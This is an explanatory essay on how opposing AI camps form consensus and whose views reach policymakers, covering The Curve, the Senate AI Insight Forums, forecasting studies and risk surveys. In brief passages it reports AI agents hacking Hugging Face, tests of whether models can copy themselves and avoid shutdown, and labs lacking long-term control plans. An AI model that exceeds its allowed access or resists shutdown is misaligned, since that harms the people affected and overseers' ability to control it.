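# How AI boosters, safety advocates, policy researchers and engineers reach agreement, and whose views reach policymakers

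## The groups involved and what counts as consensus

AI policy consists of the laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments that govern how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Much of it starts as an open letter, expert report, draft bill or other text that people who disagree about AI wrote or endorsed together. Some of them think advanced AI could end human life. Some think delaying it would let people die whom it could have saved. Others think both worries distract from the harm AI systems already do. People from all these camps have still accepted some of the same claims and recommendations. These are consensus items, and how much weight each deserves depends on who agreed to it and what counted as agreeing.

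### Three outlooks

Boosters expect large benefits from AI and think that slowing it down is the greater danger. They include Jason Crawford, founder of the nonprofit Roots of Progress Institute. Those who hold a stronger form of this view are called accelerationists, and the usual example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Safety advocates give priority to preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. They include Brian McGrail, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. Present-harms critics give priority to harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. They include Amba Kak, who co-leads the AI Now Institute and has advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI.

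Crawford, McGrail and Kak shared a stage at the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, a Harvard event in November 2025. The center calls the camps accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. Its Harvard course page, *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describes skeptics as people who doubt that AI will be transformative and who want attention on existing problems such as bias. These are separate beliefs, since someone can expect AI to change nearly everything and still think surveillance is a more pressing problem than extinction.

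A 2023 essay on the web forum LessWrong, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, uses much the same division and argues that two of the camps side against the third on almost every important question. At that year's Munk Debate on whether AI poses an existential threat, the booster Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose main concern was present harms, argued the same side for quite different reasons. Commenters objected that the division had no place for Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These are frontier AI companies, meaning developers of the most capable general-purpose models. All three men have publicly worried about extinction while building the technology. The essay's author agreed that positions need to be separated from people.

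The number of camps also depends on the source and on how people are sorted. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used an AI system to summarize the views in some 400,000 tweets from about 740 accounts. It identified five groups, including "High P(doom)ers" (people who think catastrophe likely) and "Open Source Democratizers". None of the five names refers to discrimination or corporate power, possibly because the data came from Twitter. Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* nicknames the present-harms camp "Bluesky AI", after a rival network. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) instead sorted people by money and political demands and counted six groups, including left-wing and right-wing populists.

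### Outlook and occupation

"Policy researcher" and "engineer" are also common labels in this debate, but they describe a person's job, which doesn't determine their view of the risks. Policy researchers work at think tanks, universities or institutes and design or assess rules for AI. Engineers, broadly defined to include research scientists, build or test AI systems.

| Outlook | Builds or studies AI systems | Works on policy or law |
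|---|---|---|
| Booster | Yann LeCun, machine-learning scientist | Will Rinehart, American Enterprise Institute |
| Safety advocate | Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Brian McGrail, Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
| Present-harms critic | Timnit Gebru, formerly at Google | Amba Kak, AI Now Institute |

Think-tank staff such as Rinehart can be mistaken for neutral. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, Rinehart (2024) reported on about a dozen meetings with people from the safety side and concluded that "we should be pressing the pedal on progress," which was probably his view before the meetings. Crawford fits both columns of the table because he spent 18 years as a software engineer, manager and startup founder before becoming an advocate.

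A person's employer is also a poor guide to their views on AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe its aim as discouraging AI regulation. Yet Gage lists OpenAI staff among the donors to Dream NYC, an ally of the safety side's network of PACs. Not all technology executives favor rapid AI development, either. Chris Hyams, who formerly ran the job site Indeed, is on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports limits on AI. His opposition to accelerationism is clear from the title of Hyams (2026), *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*.

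Some people have two employers. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), lists posts in two departments of Carnegie Mellon University and at Google DeepMind, so an organizer balancing a panel could correctly count her as academia or as industry. Joint documents tend to identify people by employer. The contributor list of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) pairs names with employers such as India's electronics ministry, the UK's AI Security Institute, Shanghai AI Lab and the Center for AI Safety. Readers can work out from the list which governments took part, but they can only guess how many of the contributors were boosters.

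Gatherings that mix these groups are fairly recent. In the 2010s, two communities worried about AI largely separately. The safety community grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, brought it together with leading AI scientists in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, according to CSER (2017), a British center for the study of existential risk that attended. The ethics community came out of research on bias, including 2016 findings about facial recognition and prison sentencing, and has had two conferences of its own, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. The two communities rarely wrote together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analyzed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined researchers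 from the same community. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made both communities' concerns a political matter. Within a year, the US Senate had brought company heads and civil rights advocates together, and later gatherings such as the Harvard event and The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, deliberately mixed the camps.

### People outside the camps

Most people affected by AI belong to no camp and write no joint statements. They enter the debate through unions, public officials and elections. Gage names the American Federation of Teachers among the backers of Guardrails Alliance. Parents may depend on public officials, such as the eight state attorneys general who, Hashim and Irwin report, sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. In November 2026 American voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centers, by Gage's count, and 56% of voters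 in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But nobody can tell from a vote against a data center what the voter thinks about, say, testing models for dangerous abilities, so any camp can claim that voter as a supporter.

Countries without frontier AI companies are in a similar position. The conference behind *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Singapore hosted it, and the 2026 contributors include staff of the Japanese and Korean safety institutes, so a country can take part through its government or its universities. But despite the word "global" in the document's title, 11 countries is a small share of the 193 in the United Nations.

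### Five meanings of "consensus"

People who announce a consensus on AI may mean any of these:

- **Unanimity.** In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, asked a room of technology and civil society leaders whether government needed a role in regulating AI, and every person raised a hand.
- **A supermajority vote.** Each of the 23 Asilomar principles for AI had the support of at least 90% of the participants at the 2017 conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).
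- **Absence of sustained objection.** International standards bodies work by this rule, under which a text can pass although some members dislike it.
- **A text that all its authors sign.** The team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, wrote a joint piece on where they agree and disagree with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology".
- **A list of signatures.** Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and many scientists endorsed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

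The standards rule has the most exact wording. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in an official technical vocabulary, defines the term as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, and a note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. Somebody still has to decide which interests are important and when an objection has gone on long enough to be "sustained". United Nations practice is looser. Hill's *Paragraph on "Consensus"* (2015), sent to an internet governance mailing list, explains that the chair proposes a text, which passes "by consensus" if nobody formally objects, whatever the reason for their silence.

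The five kinds of agreement support different conclusions. A single holdout can block unanimity, which pushes whoever writes the question towards wording nobody could refuse. A 90% vote can pass despite a few holdouts, and the total number of voters is known. A signature list shows who agreed, but not how many people read the text and declined to sign. A jointly written text commits its authors to every sentence, but it may have only a few authors. The 2025 Singapore document is hard to classify. Its compilers aimed at "points of broad consensus" and reached them through several rounds of written and spoken feedback, a process closest to the standards rule.

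People can sign a statement and still have doubts about parts of it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, and Dan Weld, of the University of Washington, both signed the Asilomar principles, one of which is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Yampolskiy backed that principle because security researchers plan for the worst case. Weld agreed with it as a matter of scientific caution but complained that it hinted at imminent superhuman AI, which he called a distraction from nearer problems such as job loss.

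### Why lawmakers want consensus, and what a selected group can show

Few legislators can judge for themselves whether a claim about an AI system is true. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* welcomed the humility of members of Congress about their limited knowledge, and Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* recorded that Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings inadequate to the subject. A senator who cannot check a technical argument can still see that people with opposite interests accept its conclusion, and can point to them later if the vote proves unpopular. Schumer made roughly this argument in public, saying that the raised hands gave senators "a message here that we have to try to act" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). After the second forum he again reported a "consensus among everybody" that government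 has to be involved (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*). Such agreement is a useful guide only on questions within the experts' competence, and technical people who agree about a danger may not know whether the law they want would survive in court. Rinehart found that just one of his dozen or so safety-minded contacts knew of the constitutional free-speech problems that AI regulation might face.

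How the participants were chosen also matters. If opinion in a field were evenly split on a question, twenty people drawn at random would all say yes about once in a million tries (one half to the twentieth power), so a unanimous random sample would be strong evidence that the field leans heavily towards yes. But if an organizer invited twenty people because they had already said yes, their agreement would not show what the rest of the field thinks.

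Real gatherings fall somewhere in between, and none of those described here chose its members at random. Asilomar was "invite-only", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The institute revised its draft after surveying attendees, then measured support for each competing version of each principle before settling the final list. The 90% figure therefore partly reflects these revisions. An organizer who recruits from a single research community may not notice who is missing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics by how far they engaged with the other field, and 95.4% fell into the category they call disengagement. A view that everyone in one of these literatures shares can easily be mistaken for the view of the whole field.

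Schumer's guests were a better test of consensus in one respect, since they included people with reasons to disagree. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) counted 20 technology and civil society leaders at the closed-door session, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. Agreement in such a group shows that several positions overlap, but not how many people hold each one. The agreement was also limited, because supporting "some role for government" commits nobody to a particular rule. Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) reported that opinions in the room differed on a bipartisan proposal for a new federal agency.

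## Who is invited: conferences and closed forums

Organizers of gatherings that mix these groups choose guests individually, and their choices limit what the attendees can agree on. The clearest example is The Curve, an annual weekend conference in Berkeley, California, hosted by the Golden Gate Institute for AI. It brings together executives from frontier AI companies, safety advocates, accelerationists, union leaders, legislators and journalists. The first one, in 2024, drew 220 people. The institute planned for 250 at the second, according to its call for applications, *The Curve 2025* (2025). About 350 came, according to *Reflections on The Curve*, a collection of attendees' comments in the institute's newsletter, Second Thoughts.

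### How The Curve picks its guests

Attendance at *The Curve*, the Golden Gate Institute for AI's 2026 event, is "by invitation only", according to its web page. But people can apply or be recommended by friends, and the organizers decide whom to invite. They want a mix of "views, expertise, and spheres of influence", so an applicant's chances presumably depend on who else has applied. For example, if many safety researchers have applied, another would add less to the mix than the first union president. Journalists go through the same process, and those who get in wear a press badge.

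An individual ticket for 2026 cost $450 for early buyers and $1,200 for late ones. Institutional tickets ran from $750 to $2,000, and a "supporter" ticket could cost $6,000. The institute offers discounts to people who can't afford this and, in rare cases, helps with travel. The price may therefore keep out fewer people than the time commitment does. Unlike a lobbyist or a lab researcher, a nurse with shifts to cover usually can't treat a weekend in Berkeley as part of the job.

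The organizers record some sessions and post the videos. Others run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, where that person works or who else attended. The Curve has a track of such sessions so that speakers can "go beyond their public positions".

### The 2026 speaker list

The institute's page for 2026 lists 88 speakers. The table counts each speaker once, under the first employer listed. It classifies institutes that have a parent university by their main work, so Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts as a think tank, while Mila, Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal, is grouped with the universities.

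| Employer | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and policy institutes | 20 |
| Universities | 13 |
| Media organizations and writers | 11 |
| Frontier AI companies | 10 |
| Advocacy groups | 8 |
| Foundations and charities | 7 |
| Government | 7 |
| Other AI companies and investors | 7 |
| Unions | 2 |
| Independent or unclear | 3 |

Two of the ten frontier-company speakers, Kasirzadeh and Anton Korinek, also hold university posts. Korinek works for both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. Counting both speakers as academics lowers the frontier-company total to 8 and raises the university total to 15. Two of the foundation speakers work for the OpenAI Foundation, and one of them co-founded OpenAI. Adding those two to the original ten gives 12. The frontier companies' share of the list therefore ranges from 9% to 14%, depending on how these four people are classified. A speaker's label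 can also change over time. Korinek, for example, spoke to senators in 2023 as a University of Virginia professor.

The seven government speakers are two members of Congress, a New York legislator and four people who work for states. None is from the federal executive branch. Golden Gate Institute for AI had advertised Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy advisor for AI, on an earlier version of its front page, but he is not on the later list. The frontier-company speakers come from three companies, and half of these speakers are from Anthropic.

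These figures don't cover everyone who attended. The page includes the words "many more to come", and Representative Ro Khanna, who spoke at the conference, isn't among the 88. Most of the few hundred people there weren't speakers. If the companies sent many junior researchers to listen, the companies' share of the audience could be well above their share of the speakers, and only the organizers would know.

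### The premise that everyone shares

The organizers say participants share "the expectation that AI will be a transformative technology". They also look for people who are working to shape AI's course, excel in their field and are open to learning from one another. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped and will change little doesn't fit this description. Neither does a warehouse worker whose schedule is set by an algorithm, unless they are also an activist or a union official.

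The organizers don't apply the premise rigidly. The guests listed in Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about large language models, and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the "normal technology" view. But Kapoor's disagreement with the other guests was narrower than the label suggests. In 2025 he appeared with the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Pariser, in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, reported that both thought the size of coding tasks AI could do on its own might quadruple within a year. They disagreed about whether AI systems would soon start improving themselves. (Talks at The Curve also fed into the joint essay that the two teams wrote.)

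At the same conference, dozens of attendees placed pins on a board to rank AI against earlier technologies by the size of its effects. Most put AI level with the rise of the human species, and a handful put it with fire, agriculture and the printing press. The only pin as low as electricity and the internet was the one the board's creator had placed to get things started.

Without a shared premise like this, the guests might spend the weekend arguing about whether AI matters. The premise also makes some agreements much easier to reach than others. Rules for monitoring automated AI R&D, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better ones, are worth discussing only if such systems are coming. Guests who expect them can go straight to the details. They have less reason to take up a complaint that Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, made at one of the Senate's forums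 in 2023. He told Miller that some kinds of AI, such as video analysis of job candidates, "don't even work". He suggested minimum performance requirements for consequential decisions, a remedy that has nothing to do with how powerful AI will become.

Pariser found "broad consensus" in 2025 that AI progress would keep accelerating, but people who doubted it had little reason to apply.

### What attendees reported

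Published accounts of The Curve are mostly favorable. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Second Thoughts that the conference "helps DC wonks see what SF technologists see". The first edition was known as a meeting of "doomers" and accelerationists, but by the second, some regulars saw it as a meeting of people from Washington and San Francisco, in which the old opponents had started to cooperate. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose long review Second Thoughts recommended, felt smarter after every substantive conversation.

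Some attendees found unexpected allies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed that Bay Area safety researchers and the hard right shared a worry about AI damaging society, and thought they could form a coalition. Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that leaders on the left and right were troubled by how much personal information AI assistants will hold. Sabrina Ross of Meta observed that people who fear AI and people who welcome it both favor transparency, the first to catch dangers early and the second to build trust. Givens was the most cautious of the three and asked whether shared concerns could "translate to shared paths forward".

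Second Thoughts asked for these comments and published them, so they aren't a fair sample of the 350. The longest account is also the most critical. Eli Pariser, author of *The Filter Bubble* and co-director of the nonprofit New_ Public, was 45 when he attended in 2025, which made him one of the older people there. He put the average age in the mid-30s, while "many of the most powerful people were in their late 20s". Pariser liked nearly everyone he met, but he thought some of the lab employees' predictions about work, relationships and politics showed no general sense of history or of how societies behave. Youth may not be the cause, since a 50-year-old engineer can be just as ignorant of labor history. But with few older people there, fewer attendees remember how earlier technologies worked out.

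Pariser also heard that union members were criticizing their leaders for engaging with AI companies at all. A union president who attends ties the union's name to whatever the event produces, even if its members haven't consented. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, still thought the trip was worthwhile. She told Second Thoughts she had heard dozens of concrete ideas for protecting students, some of which the union hoped to include in its training.

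The Second Thoughts essay *A Coalition For The Future* describes the temptation to believe that "the true deliberations" about AI can happen only at conferences like The Curve. Shakeel Hashim, editor of Transformer, was struck by the distance between the people at The Curve and everyone else.

The mood was darker in October 2026. A few months earlier, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had since described their progress towards AI that can train its successors. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) sensed "fear and dread bordering on panic" beneath the friendly surface. Most people he spoke with seemed to accept a scenario in which AI agents set the research agenda by the end of 2027. An employee of a major lab told him that the companies all had plans for controlling their systems over the next 14 months, but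 that nobody had a reasonable plan for after that. Pariser warned that he had seen only a small part of the event.

The most newsworthy agreement appears in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, where the journalist Casey Newton (2026) reported that multiple speakers said society may want to limit how intelligent AI systems become. They gave few details, and Newton noted that nobody yet has the power to enforce such a limit and that the US government actively opposes restrictions of this kind. The sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, so Newton couldn't say who the speakers were. Readers therefore can't tell whether the agreement is one company's position or a surprising consensus between, say, a venture capitalist and a union president. Newton was also a listed speaker and has a fiancé who works at Anthropic.

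### The Senate's nine forums

The Senate AI Insight Forums gave their guests much more direct access to policymakers. Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young hosted nine closed sessions between September and December 2023. Wagstaff (2025), a former Senate AI adviser, contrasts them in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* with ordinary committee hearings, which have about three witnesses. The forums had about 18 guests each. By Miller's session counts, guests filled 165 seats in all, with two people attending twice.

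After six of the Senate's forums, Miller had counted 108 guests, including 44 from industry (about 41%), nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. On The Curve's 2026 speaker list, frontier companies, other AI firms and investors together make up 19%. By this measure, the Senate's guest list favored business more than the speaker list of a conference held near where the industry is based.

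The figures for civil society are harder to compare because Miller's category includes think tanks and unions as well as campaign groups, and these can want very different laws. The equivalent rows for The Curve, including foundations, come to 42% of its speakers, slightly more than the Senate's share. But unions filled 13 of the first 127 seats at the forums, or about 10%, compared with 2% of The Curve's list. The senators also heard from the heads of the NAACP, Color of Change and the National Fair Housing Alliance, while no civil rights organization appears on The Curve's list of 88.

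Totals across the nine sessions also hide how the guests were distributed. The first forum got most of the attention and drew more than 65 senators, and about 60% of its guests were well-known figures from technology companies. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any part of the eighth, on extreme risks, where Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke. At the ninth, on national security, Miller found only two civil society groups and one union among the technology and defense companies. Mike Capps, a software executive who attended the seventh, told Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, that about 80 congressional staffers were taking notes, so the later guests had an audience, though it included fewer senators.

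Attending didn't guarantee much speaking time either. At the fourth forum, sixteen guests shared two hours. Dominique Harrison, of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, ran out of time to return to the effects of biased lending algorithms on communities of color. Several people present told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the speaking time.

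Complaints about the guest list began before the first session. More than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer asking for a voice, according to Axios (2023), and he replied that the group was already "balanced and diverse". Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that technology companies could lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*. Her objection was too strong for the nine forums together, given the number of unions and civil rights groups that eventually came, but it was closer to the truth about the first.

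Some groups that were invited also objected. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group whose president spoke at the sixth forum, called the process "anything but transparent". Kak and Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums a stalling tactic that diverted momentum for regulation into a process dominated by industry. When the four senators published their policy roadmap in May 2024, the privacy group EPIC and 52 other organizations and advocates responded with their own report (EPIC, 2024). The senators had invited critics but didn't win their support for the roadmap, so an invitation alone doesn't produce consensus.

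### Two conferences closer to Washington

The nonprofit Fathom runs the Ashby Workshops at a resort in Middleburg, Virginia, about an hour from Washington. The workshops drew 180 people in January 2025 and more than 150 in 2026. The 2026 guests included labor advocates and members of faith communities as well as the usual technologists and officials. Fathom says in *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) that it relies on philanthropists and takes no money from corporations.

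The host also writes the account of what the guests agreed on. The 2026 report recommends independent organizations to verify AI systems, an idea Fathom itself promotes, but does not give the number of guests who supported it. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops 2025 Report Highlights* (2025) reported a "strong consensus" that the United States should lead the world in AI. Leaders meeting outside Washington could be expected to hold that view, and a similar group in Beijing probably would not have shared it. The reports are more informative about disagreement. In 2026, former White House officials from the Biden and Trump administrations agreed that the stakes were high but split over whether to act now, for example with export controls, or keep policy flexible.

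The Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference, in Washington, is more specialized. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, runs it with three think tanks, and attendance grew from over 150 in 2025 to over 200 in March 2026. The talks covered subjects such as how to tell which version of a model produced an answer. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, says the question was whether the tools for AI governance will work, "not whether AI governance is needed." That premise is stronger than The Curve's and would put off anyone who thinks new rules are a mistake. But the program also covered present harms. Stephen Casper of MIT argued that sexual deepfakes are the first real test of AI safety and that the field has failed it.

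These events draw on many of the same people. Of the six keynote speakers FAR.AI named for 2025, five have also been on The Curve's lists. The Curve's 2026 list included two of Fathom's leaders and at least five people who had spoken at the Senate forums, among them Bengio and the economist Tyler Cowen. When the same recommendation comes out of events in Berkeley, Middleburg and Washington, a legislator may think three separate groups reached the same conclusion, when it could have come from one overlapping group.

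### Candor and accountability

The argument for closed forums is that people say different things when the public is listening. VentureBeat reported that Schumer wanted experts to talk to one another and look for consensus while senators "just listen". Capps thought this worked because no senator was looking for a partisan moment to put on television. Young, one of the hosts, was surprised by how little the participants disagreed about government's role. An executive who might accept a limit on AI development also has good reason to test the idea in private first, since investors and rivals would take a public remark as a change of company policy.

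How much the rule increases candor is hard to measure. Amodei, of Anthropic, had already called in public for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, so at least one company leader didn't need anonymity to raise the subject. The rule probably matters more to junior employees and to officials whose bosses disagree with them.

Closed sessions mainly disadvantage the people outside them. Warren called closed sessions for technology companies a "terrible precedent" and asked why even reporters couldn't attend. A speaker who favors a limit on AI in Berkeley could lobby against it in Washington a week later, and nobody who heard both could say so. Claims about what happened in the room are also hard to check. Schumer asked the guests at the eighth forum for their probability of an AI catastrophe, and Russell, a participant with strong views of his own, reported that those who said zero were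 almost exactly those with a financial interest. There is no public transcript to check his account against.

Organizers have tried several ways of releasing part of the record:

| Gathering | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| The Curve | A speaker list and recordings of some sessions |
| Senate AI Insight Forums | Full guest lists and written statements |
| Ashby Workshops | The host's report, with quotations by consent |
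| Technical Innovations for AI Policy | Recordings and summaries of named speakers' talks |

The Senate forums drew the strongest complaints about secrecy, but they left one of the better records. The Senate AI Working Group published the guest list and links to the written statements, so anyone can read what each organization asked for, though not how it responded when challenged. Public forums would have shown those exchanges, but senators would still have chosen the speakers, as they did for the Senate's open hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists Sam Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the witnesses at those hearings.

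## What the camps disagree about

People who oppose each other on an AI bill may disagree about how capable AI will become, how much risk its benefits justify, whom to trust with power over it, or which harms to tackle first. They often mistake one of these disagreements for another. The Second Thoughts essay *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* gives the example of Andreessen's manifesto, which counts "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the bad ideas holding back technology. The essay traces such apparent clashes of values to unstated beliefs about facts, and suggests that opponents of regulation mostly think AI "won't be that big a deal". That describes boosters poorly, since they expect a great deal from AI, but it fits some other opponents of new rules.

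### Forecasts: how capable, how soon and how dangerous

In an October 2023 interview, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output. Two months earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed that AI would add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual US growth. Emergency preparations that seem sensible given Christiano's forecast would seem absurd to someone who accepts Cowen's. By September 2026, Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

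In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion could narrow a gap like this. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction. The worried participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

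The gap between the two groups barely narrowed. The skeptics' median forecast of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse with no recovery) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though the skeptics' arguments weren't the main reason. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

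The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. For each one, they estimated the probability of a yes and what their risk forecast would be after either answer. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar organization would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the skeptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while a no would reassure the other side. On average, though, the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. The near-term economic effects of AI, a common topic of public debate, were a weak crux.

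Most of the remaining disagreement was about the longer run. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100 (90% for the skeptics, 88% for the worried group). But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar odds of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years (40% for the worried group, 30% for the skeptics). Rosenberg and colleagues connect the difference in timing to broader worldviews. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

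These 22 people came from opposite ends of the debate. The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a broader panel of 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which Narayanan co-wrote, describes this panel. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered the second monthly survey, including 63 computer scientists and 97 think-tank researchers. That is about 82% of the panel, but the figure isn't comparable with the response rate of a survey sent to strangers, because panelists had already agreed to take part.

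The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median forecast date, assuming they do, was 2050. The demanding definition of AGI required a commercial system that beats a top-10% professional at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Experts also expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, with 80% success. AI had nearly reached that level before the survey closed, with METR measuring 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8.

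Experts' estimates of the danger from AI depend heavily on how fast they assume it will advance. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports their estimates of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant, and 10% if it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. The likelihood of the faster scenario is less clear. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* now acknowledges that a published figure of 23% for rapid progress wasn't a plain probability, because the question had asked panelists to predict one another's later judgments.

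The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. Of these, 2,778 (15%) replied. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%, or 10% on one version of the question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

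AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers dominated the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This doesn't answer Dietterich's objection that asking for a probability of extinction already makes extinction seem a serious possibility. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found, by contrast, that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Both results could be right, since someone can think about powerful machines without knowing the safety literature. The second result also doesn't show whether reading about safety causes worry or worried people read more about it.

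| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 skeptics in the structured debate (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| 11 worried participants in the same debate | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | 5% to 10%, depending on the question |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

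The rows aren't strictly comparable because the outcomes differ, but the estimates clearly depend a great deal on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The 111 security practitioners and policymakers surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* gave a median best guess of 2032 for AGI, 18 years before the expert panel's date, though the definitions may differ. A legislator who hears only one of these groups could easily mistake its median for the view of experts in general.

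### Why there is no simple middle ground

*AI 2027* describes very fast progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society about as gradually as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that it is surprisingly hard to find a middle ground, because the two views rest on different accounts of how technology comes to affect society.

In their account, building a more capable model is only the first of four stages. Developers must then turn it into useful products, people must learn to use them, and organizations and laws must adapt. Each stage can move only so fast, and a better model doesn't eliminate the later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Society therefore has many chances to shape AI's effects after a company has built a model.

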